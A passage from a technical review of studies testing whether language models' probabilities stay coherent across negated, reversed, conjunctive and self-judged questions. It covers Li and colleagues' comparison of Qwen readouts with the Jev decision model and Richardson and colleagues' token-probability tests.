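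A gap that survives repetition and rewording can still be an artefact. Such gaps arise if the classifier always splits long replies, the model always declines the harder question, or the temperature always sharpens the shares. Researchers have to check for these causes separately, for instance by grouping a sample of the replies by hand.

Monotonicity also needs a different calculation. It is normal for the full question's share to be well below the second step's, so only a full-question share that is persistently higher counts as a violation, and the researcher has to test each question separately. With three wordings, 16 replies to each and true shares near 0.8, the full question's average share would have to exceed the second step's by at least 0.16 for the difference to be two standard errors above zero.

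## Tests that compare answers to negated and reversed questions

Far more studies compare a model's answers to linked questions than compare its probabilities. These studies ask a question and its negation or converse, then record whether the two answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) relies on the fact that two contradictory answers cannot both be right, so a contradiction exposes an error even on questions that nobody can answer. How the researchers obtained each answer determines what a contradiction shows about the share of samples in which the model gives that answer.

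### From answers to shares

At temperature 0, the software picks the most likely token, so if the only possible replies are "yes" and "no", a "yes" means that "yes" has a probability above 0.5. If a model answers "yes" to both a statement and its negation, the two probabilities of "yes" therefore sum to more than 1. If it answers "no" to both, they sum to less than 1. For one-word replies, the same is true at every other temperature, because changing the temperature never moves a probability across 0.5. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) uses this rule as a filter, keeping a statement only if the model's most likely answers to it and to its negation are opposite. In the paper's example, the model labeled as true both the statement that the number one comes before zero and the statement that it comes after zero.

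The yes-or-no answers don't show how large a violation is. Shares of 0.51 and 0.51 produce the same two "yes" answers as shares of 1 and 1. A pair can also pass the test while breaking the rule badly. For example, shares of 0.95 and 0.45 produce "yes" and "no", as they should, but sum to 1.40 instead of 1.

If the researchers instead sample one reply to each question at a normal temperature, a contradiction does not prove that the model's probabilities are incoherent. Suppose a coherent model assigns probability 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation. It says "yes" to both with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and "no" to both with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so it contradicts itself 48% of the time. For a statement with probability p, the rate is 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99. If the researchers take the majority of 15 replies to each question, the two majorities still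 contradict each other 34% of the time at 0.6, but less than 1% of the time at 0.8.

Reasoning models need repeated sampling even at temperature 0, because the model then follows only one line of reasoning. That line's answer may not be the one most lines of reasoning would reach.

A real clash between majority answers is in one way better evidence than a gap between shares, because the quiz contestant who always gives the likelier answer cannot produce it. But someone with coherent beliefs who says "yes" to anything at least 40% likely can produce it, by saying "yes" to both a question and its negation when each is 50% likely. So the clash shows that the shares are not credences, and a lean towards "yes" may fully explain it.

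### Negated questions

Kassner and Schütze (2020) tested models that fill in a missing word and found that they often supplied the same word for "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study of this kind, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They built 105,048 pairs of questions about facts, logic puzzles and images by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 40% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52% and Llama 3.1 8B in 71%.

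"What is not the capital of Spain?" has many right answers, so an answer's share doesn't have to match the probability of the corresponding negated statement, but it does have an upper limit. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes a consistent model as one that puts probability only on answers it believes valid, with the valid answers competing for that probability. On this account, an answer's share can't exceed the probability that the answer is right. The share of "Madrid" in reply to the negated question can therefore be at most 1 minus its share in reply to the original. A model that names Madrid 95% of the time when asked for the capital may name it at most 5% of the time when asked what is not the capital.

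A coherent model should therefore repeat an answer less often when it was more confident in that answer. Yoon and colleagues found that models instead repeated confident answers more often, a pattern that sampling noise cannot produce. Llama's 71% would be compatible with the limit only if its original answers in those cases had an average share of at most 0.29.

The cause seems to lie in how models process the word "not" rather than in what they have learned about Spain. Yoon and colleagues examined one attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier words, in Gemma 3 12B. This head helps retrieve the original answer. Negation cut its attention to the relevant words from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed to. In the failures, the negation had an effect, but one too weak to overturn a well-supported answer. The model may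 also have repeated some answers because it read the question charitably, since a person who hears "What is not the capital of Spain?" might well assume a slip of the tongue.

Yes/no questions are closer to a true test of complementarity, but answers to negated questions can be ambiguous in English. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, takes an example from Ghosh and colleagues (2025), who studied fact-checking queries with "not", "and" and "or". Llama 2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" These answers may not contradict each other, because many English speakers would also answer "yes" to the second question to mean that an albatross is an organism.

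Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, measured how much this ambiguity matters. They gave 29 models short premises, such as "Savir must be at the party", and asked whether a conclusion, such as that Savir will probably be there, was correct. The models answered each question once at temperature 0, with reasoning switched off where possible, so the answers mostly show which reply was more likely. The researchers worded the negated questions either as "Is it incorrect that …?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that …?" or with "not correct" and "not valid" instead. The right answer is supposed to be the same with either wording.

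| Model | "Yes" to "incorrect" or "invalid" | "Yes" to "not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The strong models apparently treat "Is it not correct that …?" as a request for agreement, which is how people often use it. A coherence test worded that way would show a large violation, mainly because of this interpretation. DeepSeek-R1 32B has a different problem in that it answers "yes" to nearly everything.

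Hasan and colleagues report accuracy for each kind of question, not how often the two answers in a pair contradict each other, but we can calculate a minimum. When the conclusion followed, Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 99.4% of the plain questions and 36.4% of the negated ones, so it must have said "yes" to both in at least 35.8% of pairs. One of the five question forms was "Does it not follow that …?", and if Sonnet always answered "yes" to it, that form alone would account for 20 of the 35.8 percentage points. The wording matters as much for Gemma 4 31B, which made essentially no errors with "valid" and "invalid" but scored 50% with "Does it follow" and "Does it not follow".

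Many of the remaining contradictions occur because models favor one answer regardless of the question. Qwen3 0.6B said "yes" to both versions in at least 84% of pairs, whether or not the conclusion followed. Its overall accuracy of 55% does not show this problem, since a model that always says "yes" is right half the time but contradicts itself on every pair. Hasan and colleagues therefore measure accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and use the lower figure as the model's score. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. The preference for one answer mostly weakened as model size increased, though not steadily, and it did not weaken among the DeepSeek models.

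Double negatives are even harder. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across rewordings in 86% of problems in propositional logic but only 50% of those with nested negation, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". A test that negates statements mechanically will create double negatives whenever the original already contains a "not".

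### Questions that allow "unknown"

"No" can be the correct answer to both "Does H follow from these premises?" and "Does the negation of H follow?", because the premises may settle neither. The two questions are therefore not negations of each other, and their "yes" shares can sum to anything up to 1 without inconsistency. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, count only sums above 1 as violations. They point out that a model can pass this test by never giving a definite verdict. Qwen2.5 3B had almost no contradictions on 204 logic problems, but it gave a definite verdict on just 7.4% of them.

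*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used problems from the same collection and let the model answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The third option restores an exact rule. The share of "true" for H must equal the share of "false" for its negation, and the two shares of "unknown" must be equal. With three options, the most likely answer can have a share below 0.5, so answering "true" to both H and its negation no longer implies that the two shares of "true" sum to more than 1. The two answers are still incoherent, because if "true" is the most likely answer for H, "false" should be the most likely answer for its negation.

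GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often satisfied the negation rule uninformatively, by answering "unknown" to both a hypothesis H and its negation. GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" to 57% of all hypotheses and to 42% of those that the premises settle. Sonnet 4.5 did so for 76% and 73%, respectively. Huang and colleagues query a model up to six times per problem. They reach the sixth query only if the model has answered "unknown" to both H and its negation, and has done so again when a second prompt discourages that answer. GPT-5.2 reached the sixth query on 54% of the problems and Sonnet 4.5 on 61%. Such pairs of "unknown" answers are the three-way counterpart of saturation. The prompts allowed no written reasoning, which probably made both models more cautious than usual.

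### "And" and "or"

When questions contain connectives such as "and" or "or", a test that applies the rules of logic to the answers will sometimes wrongly mark a model as inconsistent when its probabilities are coherent. The table lists patterns of majority answers to yes/no questions and whether any coherent probabilities could produce each pattern.

| Majority answers | Coherent? | Reason or example |
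|---|---|---|
| "A and B": yes; "A": no | No | The conjunction has more than 0.5, its part less |
| "A": yes; "B": yes; "A and B": no | Yes | 0.7, 0.7 and 0.49 |
| "A": yes; "A or B": no | No | The part has more than 0.5, the disjunction less |
| "A": no; "B": no; "A or B": yes | Yes | 0.4, 0.4 and 0.64 |

All four patterns are logically inconsistent, but only two break the rules of probability. A study that reports a single inconsistency rate for queries with "and" and "or" therefore mixes real violations with answers a careful forecaster could give.

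Hasan and colleagues tested whether 29 models can tell valid inferences about probability from invalid ones. Two things can each be probable without being probable together, so a model told only that each is probable should refuse to conclude that both together are probable. On average, the models refused 52% of the time when the premises described two people at one event and 39% of the time when they described one person doing two things. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second, while Opus 4.7 was nearly perfect in both. The reverse inference, from a probable conjunction to a probable part, is valid, and the models accepted it 85% to 89% of the time. Because the prompt supplies the premises, these questions test whether a model knows a rule of probability, which it could still break in its own answers about the world.

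### Reversed questions

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". After training on facts that put the description first, as this one does, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. After training on facts that put the name first, it gave the right description for a name 50% of the time and the right name for a description 0% of the time. In that last test, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference.

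The same paper tested real facts. GPT-4 could name the parent in 79% of requests about 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. The two percentages have different bases, because Berglund and colleagues asked the reversed question only about the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had found the parent. Its forward score on those pairs is therefore 100%. A success also required only one correct reply in ten, so for two-thirds of the pairs GPT-4 never named the celebrity in ten replies. If its probability of naming the celebrity were 0.26, ten misses in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so most of these probabilities must be low.

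A low probability for an answer to the reversed question doesn't by itself break the rules of probability if several answers are correct. If someone has four children, the question "Who is this person's child?" has four correct answers, and a model that picks evenly among them gives each a probability of 0.25. Many people may also share the parent's name, which adds more correct answers. A model that chose evenly among four children would have only a 6% chance of never naming the celebrity in ten tries, but a coherent model could instead always name the eldest.

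The low share does break a rule if the model treats the question as having one right answer, because the reversed share should then be at least as high as the forward one. The researcher also has to form a valid converse, and swapping two names may not be enough. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". Refusals also make the celebrity test harder to interpret, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about individuals. But the Llama 1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than at naming the celebrity.

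Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoid most of these difficulties and measure something very close to answer-class probability. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote questions in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. They discarded any fact for which a search found more than one right answer to a question. Each of 13 models answered every question eight times at temperature 1, and the researchers counted a question as known if more than half of the gradable replies were correct.

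Among facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it answered the direct question correctly more than half the time for 82.9% and the reverse question for 74%, with reasoning off. The reverse figure should be at least as high as the direct one, but 12 of the 13 models showed a gap in this direction. For at least about 9% of these facts, GPT-5 passed the threshold on the direct question but not on the reverse. Noise from eight replies can't explain the difference, because both forms would pass the threshold equally often if their true shares of correct answers were equal. Among answer-level tests, these are the clearest violations in a strong model.

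Reasoning before answering cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice questions, the reversed form was easier than the direct one for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The multiple-choice result is weaker support for this than it seems, because a model given "Oasis" as an option can recall where Oasis first played and check that against the question, using only the forward direction.

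Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give a reason to prefer the second reading. They studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse by having a model predict hidden words anywhere in a sentence. These methods worked only if the model had to predict each of the two names during training. Measurements of the models' internal states suggested that they stored the forward and reverse directions as separate entries rather than as one fact. If large chatbots store facts this way too, agreement between the two shares depends on whether training covered both directions. A model that reasons before answering can correct the mismatch by generating candidates and checking each one in the forward direction.

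### Generating an answer and judging it

When only one answer to an open question can be right, the share of probability a model gives an answer must equal the share it gives "yes" when asked whether that answer is right. Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues (2024) studied the corresponding failure, in which a model gives an answer and then rejects it when asked to judge it. According to *RankAlign* (2025), Li and colleagues scored whether the model's answer and its judgment agreed, and considered only answers the model had generated itself.

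A coherent model will reject many of its own answers under this design. With the earlier shares of 0.69 for Canberra, 0.25 for Sydney and 0.06 for Melbourne, the model samples "Canberra" with probability 0.69 and then accepts it with probability 0.69, and likewise for the others. It therefore accepts its own answer with probability 0.69² + 0.25² + 0.06² = 0.54 and rejects it 46% of the time. The problem can remain at temperature 0, because a model can coherently reject its most likely answer if that answer's share is below 0.5, as the quiz contestant did with Canberra. Self-rejection shows a violation only if the open answer has a share above 0.5 and "no" is the more likely verdict.

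*RankAlign* proposes a broader standard, under which the model should rank all candidate answers in the same order whether it generates or judges them. Coherence requires this when a question has only one right answer, because the share of "yes" for each answer must then equal its share among the generated replies. When several answers are right, as in the earlier example of naming a city in Australia, coherence requires only that the share of "yes" for an answer be at least as high as its share among the replies.

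*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports newer tests of this many-answer kind. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced something with a stated property and then judged whether their own output had it. Agreement is scored so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Give a valid example of a concept | 0.89 |
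| Give an invalid example | 0.67 |
| List true attributes | 0.78 |
| List wrong attributes | 0.91 |
| List true examples | 0.60 |

If chance agreement on a yes/no verdict is one half, a score of 0.89 means that the models accepted about 94% of the examples they had offered as valid. A coherent model that offers examples it considers 94% likely to be right would do the same, so these rejections may reflect ordinary uncertainty. The lower score for invalid examples is harder to explain this way, because a model can choose something that is obviously not an instance.

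Agreement between what a model generates and how it judges that output did not indicate reliability. On medical cases, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher agreement also reproduced more of the errors physicians had confirmed. A model that accepts everything it writes would have perfect agreement on every task that asks for a valid example.

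## Token probabilities on negations and exhaustive labels

Token probabilities show how large a violation is, with almost none of the noise that comes from having only 16 replies to a question. Li and colleagues, who devised the two-run noise floor for negation pairs, used token probabilities to test whether a model's probabilities for three exhaustive labels were consistent with each other. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) examined how base models complete sentences such as "A Golden Retriever is a ___". Neither study sampled replies and grouped them by meaning, so neither measured answer-class probability.

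### Ten questions about three labels

Li and colleagues used 160 items, each with three possible labels. For the 100 items from ChaosNLI, the task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For the 60 from PubMedQA, the task is to decide whether passages from a medical study support answering a research question "yes" or "no", or leave the answer uncertain. Every prompt defines the three labels and states that exactly one applies, so the logical links follow from the prompt.

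For each label X, with Y and Z as the other two, the researchers asked three yes/no questions:

- Is it true that the label is X?
- Is it true that the label is not X?
- Is it true that the label is either Y or Z?

With three labels this makes nine questions, and the tenth asks which label applies. If s, n and d are the probabilities of "yes" to the three forms, coherence requires

s(X) + n(X) = 1

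n(X) = d(X) = s(Y) + s(Z)

s(X) + s(Y) + s(Z) = 1

The wording "Is it true that the label is not X?" avoids the ambiguity that Hasan and colleagues found in questions such as "Is it not correct that …?"

The language model was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning switched off. For the first-token readout, the researchers prompted the model to answer with one word, "yes" or "no". They added up the probabilities of all first tokens that mean "yes", did the same for "no", and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. For the stated readout, the model wrote a probability for each answer. The researchers collected stated probabilities only for the labels and their negations, not for the "either Y or Z" questions.

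The third set of probabilities came from Jev, which the company TypeSafe released on 15 September 2026. For each question, Jev returns a probability for every answer on a list that the user supplies. According to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), TypeSafe describes the training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward. TypeSafe also denies that Jev is a large language model. A difference between Jev and Qwen could therefore have many causes, and it doesn't show what training a language model to output probabilities would achieve.

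| 480 negation pairs | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of s + n from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 | 0.064 |
| Average of s + n − 1, keeping the sign | −0.264 | +0.054 | +0.054 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 from 1 | 66.5% | 11.9% | 19.0% |
| "No" to both | 196 | 10 | 1 |
| "Yes" to both | 4 | 47 | 31 |

Here "no" to both questions means that both probabilities of "yes" were below 0.5. A bettor's guaranteed profit on a negation pair is half the gap, so the bettor would make an average of about 0.15 per pair against the first-token probabilities and about 0.03 against Jev's.

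The stated probabilities have a smaller average gap than the first-token ones, but they are very coarse. In 960 answers the model used only eight different values, and 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of them. If it writes 0.95 for a statement and 0.05 for its negation, the two sum to exactly 1, but if it writes 0.95 for both, they sum to 1.90, a gap of 0.90. If all 57 pairs with the same answer twice had a gap that large, they alone would account for 0.107 of the average gap of 0.122. The stated probabilities of a statement and its negation therefore seem to sum to about 1 most of the time and to be far off in roughly one pair out of eight.

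### Confidence, double negatives and repeat noise

Li and colleagues checked whether confidence, rather than incoherence, could explain the difference between Jev and the first-token readout, since saturated probabilities can look coherent. On the 253 pairs where the two systems' probabilities for the unnegated statement were within 0.10 of each other, Jev's gap fell to 0.028 and Qwen's only to 0.257, leaving a difference of 0.229. The unnegated questions can account for at most 0.10 of that difference, so at least 0.13 must come from the negated questions.

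Jev's average gap was 0.142 when it gave the statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's first-token gap changed little between the same two ranges, from 0.296 to 0.272. In many pairs in the more extreme range, Qwen gave "the label is X" a probability near 0 but gave "the label is not X" a probability well below 1.

Double negatives don't seem to explain most of the gap. A model might read "the label is not contradiction" backwards, because "contradiction" and "negative" already denote falsity. But when the researchers removed these two labels, Qwen's gap rose to 0.385, while Jev's fell slightly to 0.057. Qwen did best on the double negatives, with gaps of 0.105 and 0.114. It did worst on "entailment", where it gave "the label is entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42.

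Jev returns slightly different probabilities for identical requests, so part of its gap could be noise. Its noise floor was 0.013, and averaging the two runs left the gap at 0.063. Qwen's first-token readout had a noise floor of about 0.006, measured on only 20 repeated items. This noise explains very little of either result, whereas sampling 16 replies per question can produce noise of 0.14.

The first-token readout discards any probability on tokens other than "yes" and "no". These two answers held a median of 0.968 of the total probability. Keeping only readouts where they held at least 0.8 changed the difference from Jev by 0.001.

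### Where the probabilities are too low or too high

Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so the probabilities of the three labels must average 1/3 on every item, and those of their complements must average 2/3. Any departure from these averages is a violation, and researchers can measure it without an answer key because the averages are the same whichever label is right. The table gives the averages implied by the departures Li and colleagues report.

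| Question | Coherent average | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.238 | 0.342 | 0.380 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.713 | 0.674 |
| Is the label Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.435 | not asked | 0.624 |

Qwen's first-token probabilities for the three labels add up to 0.71 on average, and Jev's to 1.14, with Jev's total exceeding 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Psychologists have found that people also often give three or more exhaustive possibilities a total above 1 when they judge each separately. Matta and colleagues found much larger totals in token probabilities, of at least 5, but there the model judged answers it had proposed itself, and the prompt did not list them as competing alternatives.

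The word "not" is probably not the main cause of Qwen's errors. The "Y or Z" question describes the same event as "not X" without using "not", and its first-token probability was even lower. Almost a third of the "Y or Z" readouts are less trustworthy because "yes" and "no" together received less than 0.8 of the probability. When Li and colleagues removed those readouts, the average distance of s + d from 1 fell from 0.343 to 0.278, still about five times Jev's 0.054. A general lean towards "no" doesn't fully explain the errors either, since it should have affected the double negatives too.

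Testing only one identity could have missed much of this. Qwen's average for "Y or Z" was only 0.041 below the sum of its averages for Y and Z, because all of these probabilities were too low. Jev's probabilities for X and for "Y or Z" added up to 1.004 on average, because it gave single labels too much probability and pairs of labels too little, and the two errors cancelled. The same errors put its average for "Y or Z" 0.137 below the sum of its averages for Y and Z.

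*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) reports a similar shortfall in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, the smallest model tested gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave that option 0.31. Across 3,427 merged options, the probability it gave "A or B" was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of its probabilities for A and B. In 31% of cases, the merged option fell at least 5 points below the likelier of its parts, which breaks monotonicity. Three general-purpose Qwen models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, whose answers the researchers measured by the probability of each option's letter, were less coherent overall. Much of the incoherence came from sensitivity to the order of the options.

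### Opposite errors from one model

Qwen's probabilities for a statement and its negation should total 1, but they total about 0.74 when read from the first token and 1.05 when the model states them. If the model has one credence in each statement, at least one readout must distort it, because accurate readouts would give equal totals even if the credences were incoherent. The totals differ by 0.32, which is more than either differs from 1, so the choice of readout matters at least as much here as the violation that each readout shows.

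Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the readout rather than from the model's underlying judgment. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the underlying judgment is coherent. Both readouts could distort credences that were already incoherent, or the model may have no single credence to measure. The two prompts also ended differently, one with a request for a single word and the other with a request for numbers, so some of the difference in results may come from the instruction rather than from how the probability was extracted.

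*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) adds evidence that the choice of answer token affects a model's verdicts. The study changed which word a model had to use to mark an answer as correct, and scored the model's verdicts against the benchmark's labels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.479 when "No" meant correct, 0.469 when "False" did and 0.754 when "0" did. Qwen2.5 14B's scores varied much less, from 0.753 to 0.838. The information a model has about an answer presumably doesn't depend on which word stands for "correct", so differences as large as Llama's suggest a problem in expressing the verdict.

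The model had to answer Li and colleagues' prompts in one word, without reasoning, so at temperature 1 the share of "yes" replies should be close to the first-token probability of "yes". Sampled answers to these prompts would then have roughly the same gap of 0.293. At temperature 0, the model would say "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs (41%), which the quiz contestant would never do.

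A temperature of 0.5 could make the gap larger. If a single pair had the average probabilities for "entailment", 0.11 and 0.42, they would become about 0.02 and 0.34, and their sum would fall from 0.53 to 0.36. These predictions don't extend to a model that reasons before it answers, or to open questions whose answers can take many forms.

### One wording and one language model

Li and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question, and they acknowledge that the study has no paraphrase control, a test of rewordings that leave the logic unchanged. The closest substitute is to compare the questions about "not X" and "Y or Z", which have the same meaning. Jev's answers to these differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation gap of 0.064, so a general sensitivity to wording could account for most of that gap. Qwen's first-token answers differed by 0.106, too little to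 explain its gap of 0.293, although another rewording might have a larger effect. Potash's method of asking in three wordings and keeping the sign of each gap would help to determine how much of the gaps is due to wording.

The comparison also uses only one language model, with reasoning off. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied complementarity almost perfectly, so their figures don't represent language models in general. They also cite Jevify, an audit published as code within days of Jev's release. It covered 4,749 families of linked questions and found a guaranteed loss of 0.081 for Jev and 0.141 to 0.205 for open language models without special training. This supports the ordering of the two systems, but not the size of the difference between them.

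Later work suggests that Jev is unusual among models that return probabilities directly. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 open models of this kind, some of which read their probabilities from the tokens for answer letters. A model passed a test if its probabilities came within 0.05 of what the rule requires. No model passed more than 32.5% of the complementarity tests. When the negated question took the form "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?", the average pass rate was 7%. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that one family of open models returned essentially the same probability whether or not the question contained a negation. If such a model gives a statement 0.9, it also gives the negation about 0.9, so the two add up to about 1.8 rather than 1.

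Low scores on these tests are informative, but a system can score high without using the text. Feng included a reference program that ignores the text and spreads its probability evenly over the options. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence across all the rules, higher than any real model, because 0.5 and 0.5 always sum to 1. In Li and colleagues' test, a system could pass every check by answering 1/3 to each single-label question and 2/3 to each complement, so they also checked accuracy. The label with the highest "yes" probability matched the reference label on 63.8% of items for Jev and 56.3% for Qwen's first-token readout.

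### Turning next tokens into statements

Richardson and colleagues tested twelve base models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The models completed sentences instead of answering questions, so the problem that Asher and Bhar raised about strings applies here too. A model may give "mammal" a low probability after "A Golden Retriever is a" only because "dog" and many other words would also fit.

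The researchers therefore replace the probability that a token comes next with a score for a different event, namely that the token is a valid way to continue. To get it, they multiply the token's odds by an estimate of the number of plausible alternatives. They take the most likely tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the probability, and compute the entropy H of that set. The effective number of alternatives is eᴴ. If the raw probability is p, the rescaled one is

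p × eᴴ / (1 − p + p × eᴴ)

If 50 continuations are equally likely, each has a raw probability of 0.02 and a rescaled probability of about 0.5. A token much more likely than its typical alternative gets a rescaled value near 1, and one much less likely gets a value near 0.

The paper illustrates this with a small model and the word "airplane". Its raw probability was 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The effective number of alternatives was about 53 for the first prompt and 61 for the second. The paper gives the rescaled values as 0.58 and 0.001, but the formula yields 0.23 and 0.002 from these numbers. The discrepancy matters because the main test depends on whether a value is above or below 0.5.

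The next step combines the rescaled values into a score for a logical rule. For a negation pair, the rule is that the token must be valid in exactly one of the two sentences. There are four possible assignments of true and false to the two events. If a and b are their rescaled probabilities, treating the events as independent gives the four assignments the probabilities ab, a(1 − b), (1 − a)b and (1 − a)(1 − b). The score is the sum over the assignments that satisfy the rule:

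a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

An example counts as consistent if its score is above the chance level, which is the score when every event has probability 0.5. For this rule, the chance level is also 0.5. Rearranging the formula shows that the score exceeds it exactly when one of the two values is above 0.5 and the other is below. The "airplane" pair passes with the published values but fails with 0.23 and 0.002, even though "airplane" is about 170 times more likely after "not".

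On negation pairs, the twelve models beat chance on only 15.9% to 23.1% of examples. If each value were above or below 0.5 at random, half the pairs would pass, so the models usually put both values on the same side. Two other ways of rescaling gave similarly low rates, 8.5% to 20.9%. The rescaling method mattered much more for pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", which can't both be true. Gemma 3 12B passed 23.8% of these with the main method and 59.4% when the researchers used the number of tokens in the plausible set instead of its entropy, so its pass rate reflects the rescaling at least as much as its knowledge of geography.

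The stable result for negation shows that these models often give a word similar probabilities after "is" and "is not", as Kassner and Schütze found for older models. It is harder to tell what this result shows about the models' beliefs. People mostly deny things that someone might have thought true, so "A Golden Retriever is not a" could naturally continue with "dog for small apartments". "Dog" may therefore be a plausible next word after both "is a" and "is not a", even though "A Golden Retriever is not a dog" is false.

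### Why larger models scored worse

The most surprising result is that larger models did worse on transitivity, the rule that if a Golden Retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a Golden Retriever is a mammal. The share of examples on which Gemma 3 models beat chance fell from 81.0% at 270 million parameters to 69.0% at 1 billion, 46.9% at 4 billion and 40.4% at 12 billion. It fell from 52.7% to 35.2% for the Llama models and from 76.4% to 56.4% for the Qwen3 models. There was a similar decline on simple implications, such as "if it is a dog, it is a mammal".

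Richardson and colleagues trace this to a shift of probability from broad terms to specific ones. One prompt, "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of", used the scientific name of the cat flea.

| Rescaled probability | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| "flea" | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| "insect" | 0.78 | 0.03 |

Under the rule, if "flea" is valid, "insect" must be valid too. The score is 1 minus the probability that "flea" is valid and "insect" is not. The small model gets 1 − 0.07 × 0.22 = 0.98 and the large one 1 − 0.83 × 0.97 = 0.19, where chance is 0.75. But the large model gave the more informative answer. The two words compete for one position, and the rescaling helps little when a model is confident, because the effective number of alternatives is then small. The test can thus penalize a model for correctly identifying the animal as a flea. Testing whether the model also assigns a high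 probability to the animal being an insect would require a separate question. The paper warns against concluding that larger models reason worse.

Some of these failures would be consistent with probability theory even if the rescaled values were credences. For Gemma 3 12B, the average values in the transitivity test were 0.64 and 0.72 for the two premises and 0.40 for the conclusion. Probability theory requires the conclusion to have at least 0.64 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.36, so these values are coherent. But an example with these values would score 1 − 0.64 × 0.72 × 0.60 = 0.72, which is below the chance level of 0.875 and counts as a failure. Individual examples may still violate the limit, but a falling pass rate doesn't measure how many do.

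The cause is the assumption that the events are independent, or factorized. Richardson and colleagues chose it because it keeps the calculation simple and because each event comes from a separate prompt. But logically linked statements are not independent. If a statement has probability 0.6 and its negation 0.4, the probability that exactly one of them is true should be 1, but the formula gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The score therefore can't distinguish a contradictory model from one that is coherent but unsure.

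Restricting answers to single tokens is another limitation. It removed more than half of the transitivity examples that had passed the quality checks, leaving 486 of 1,091 for Gemma and 307 for the other two families. It also excludes most of the cases that grouping by meaning is meant to handle, since "dog", "a kind of dog" and "canine" count as different events or don't count at all.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested how base models from five families change their probabilities when the prompt supplies evidence. Larger and more capable models came closer to what Bayes' rule requires. So the decline in Richardson and colleagues' study, which used a different measure, is not evidence that coherence in general gets worse with size.

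### An earlier test in an artificial language

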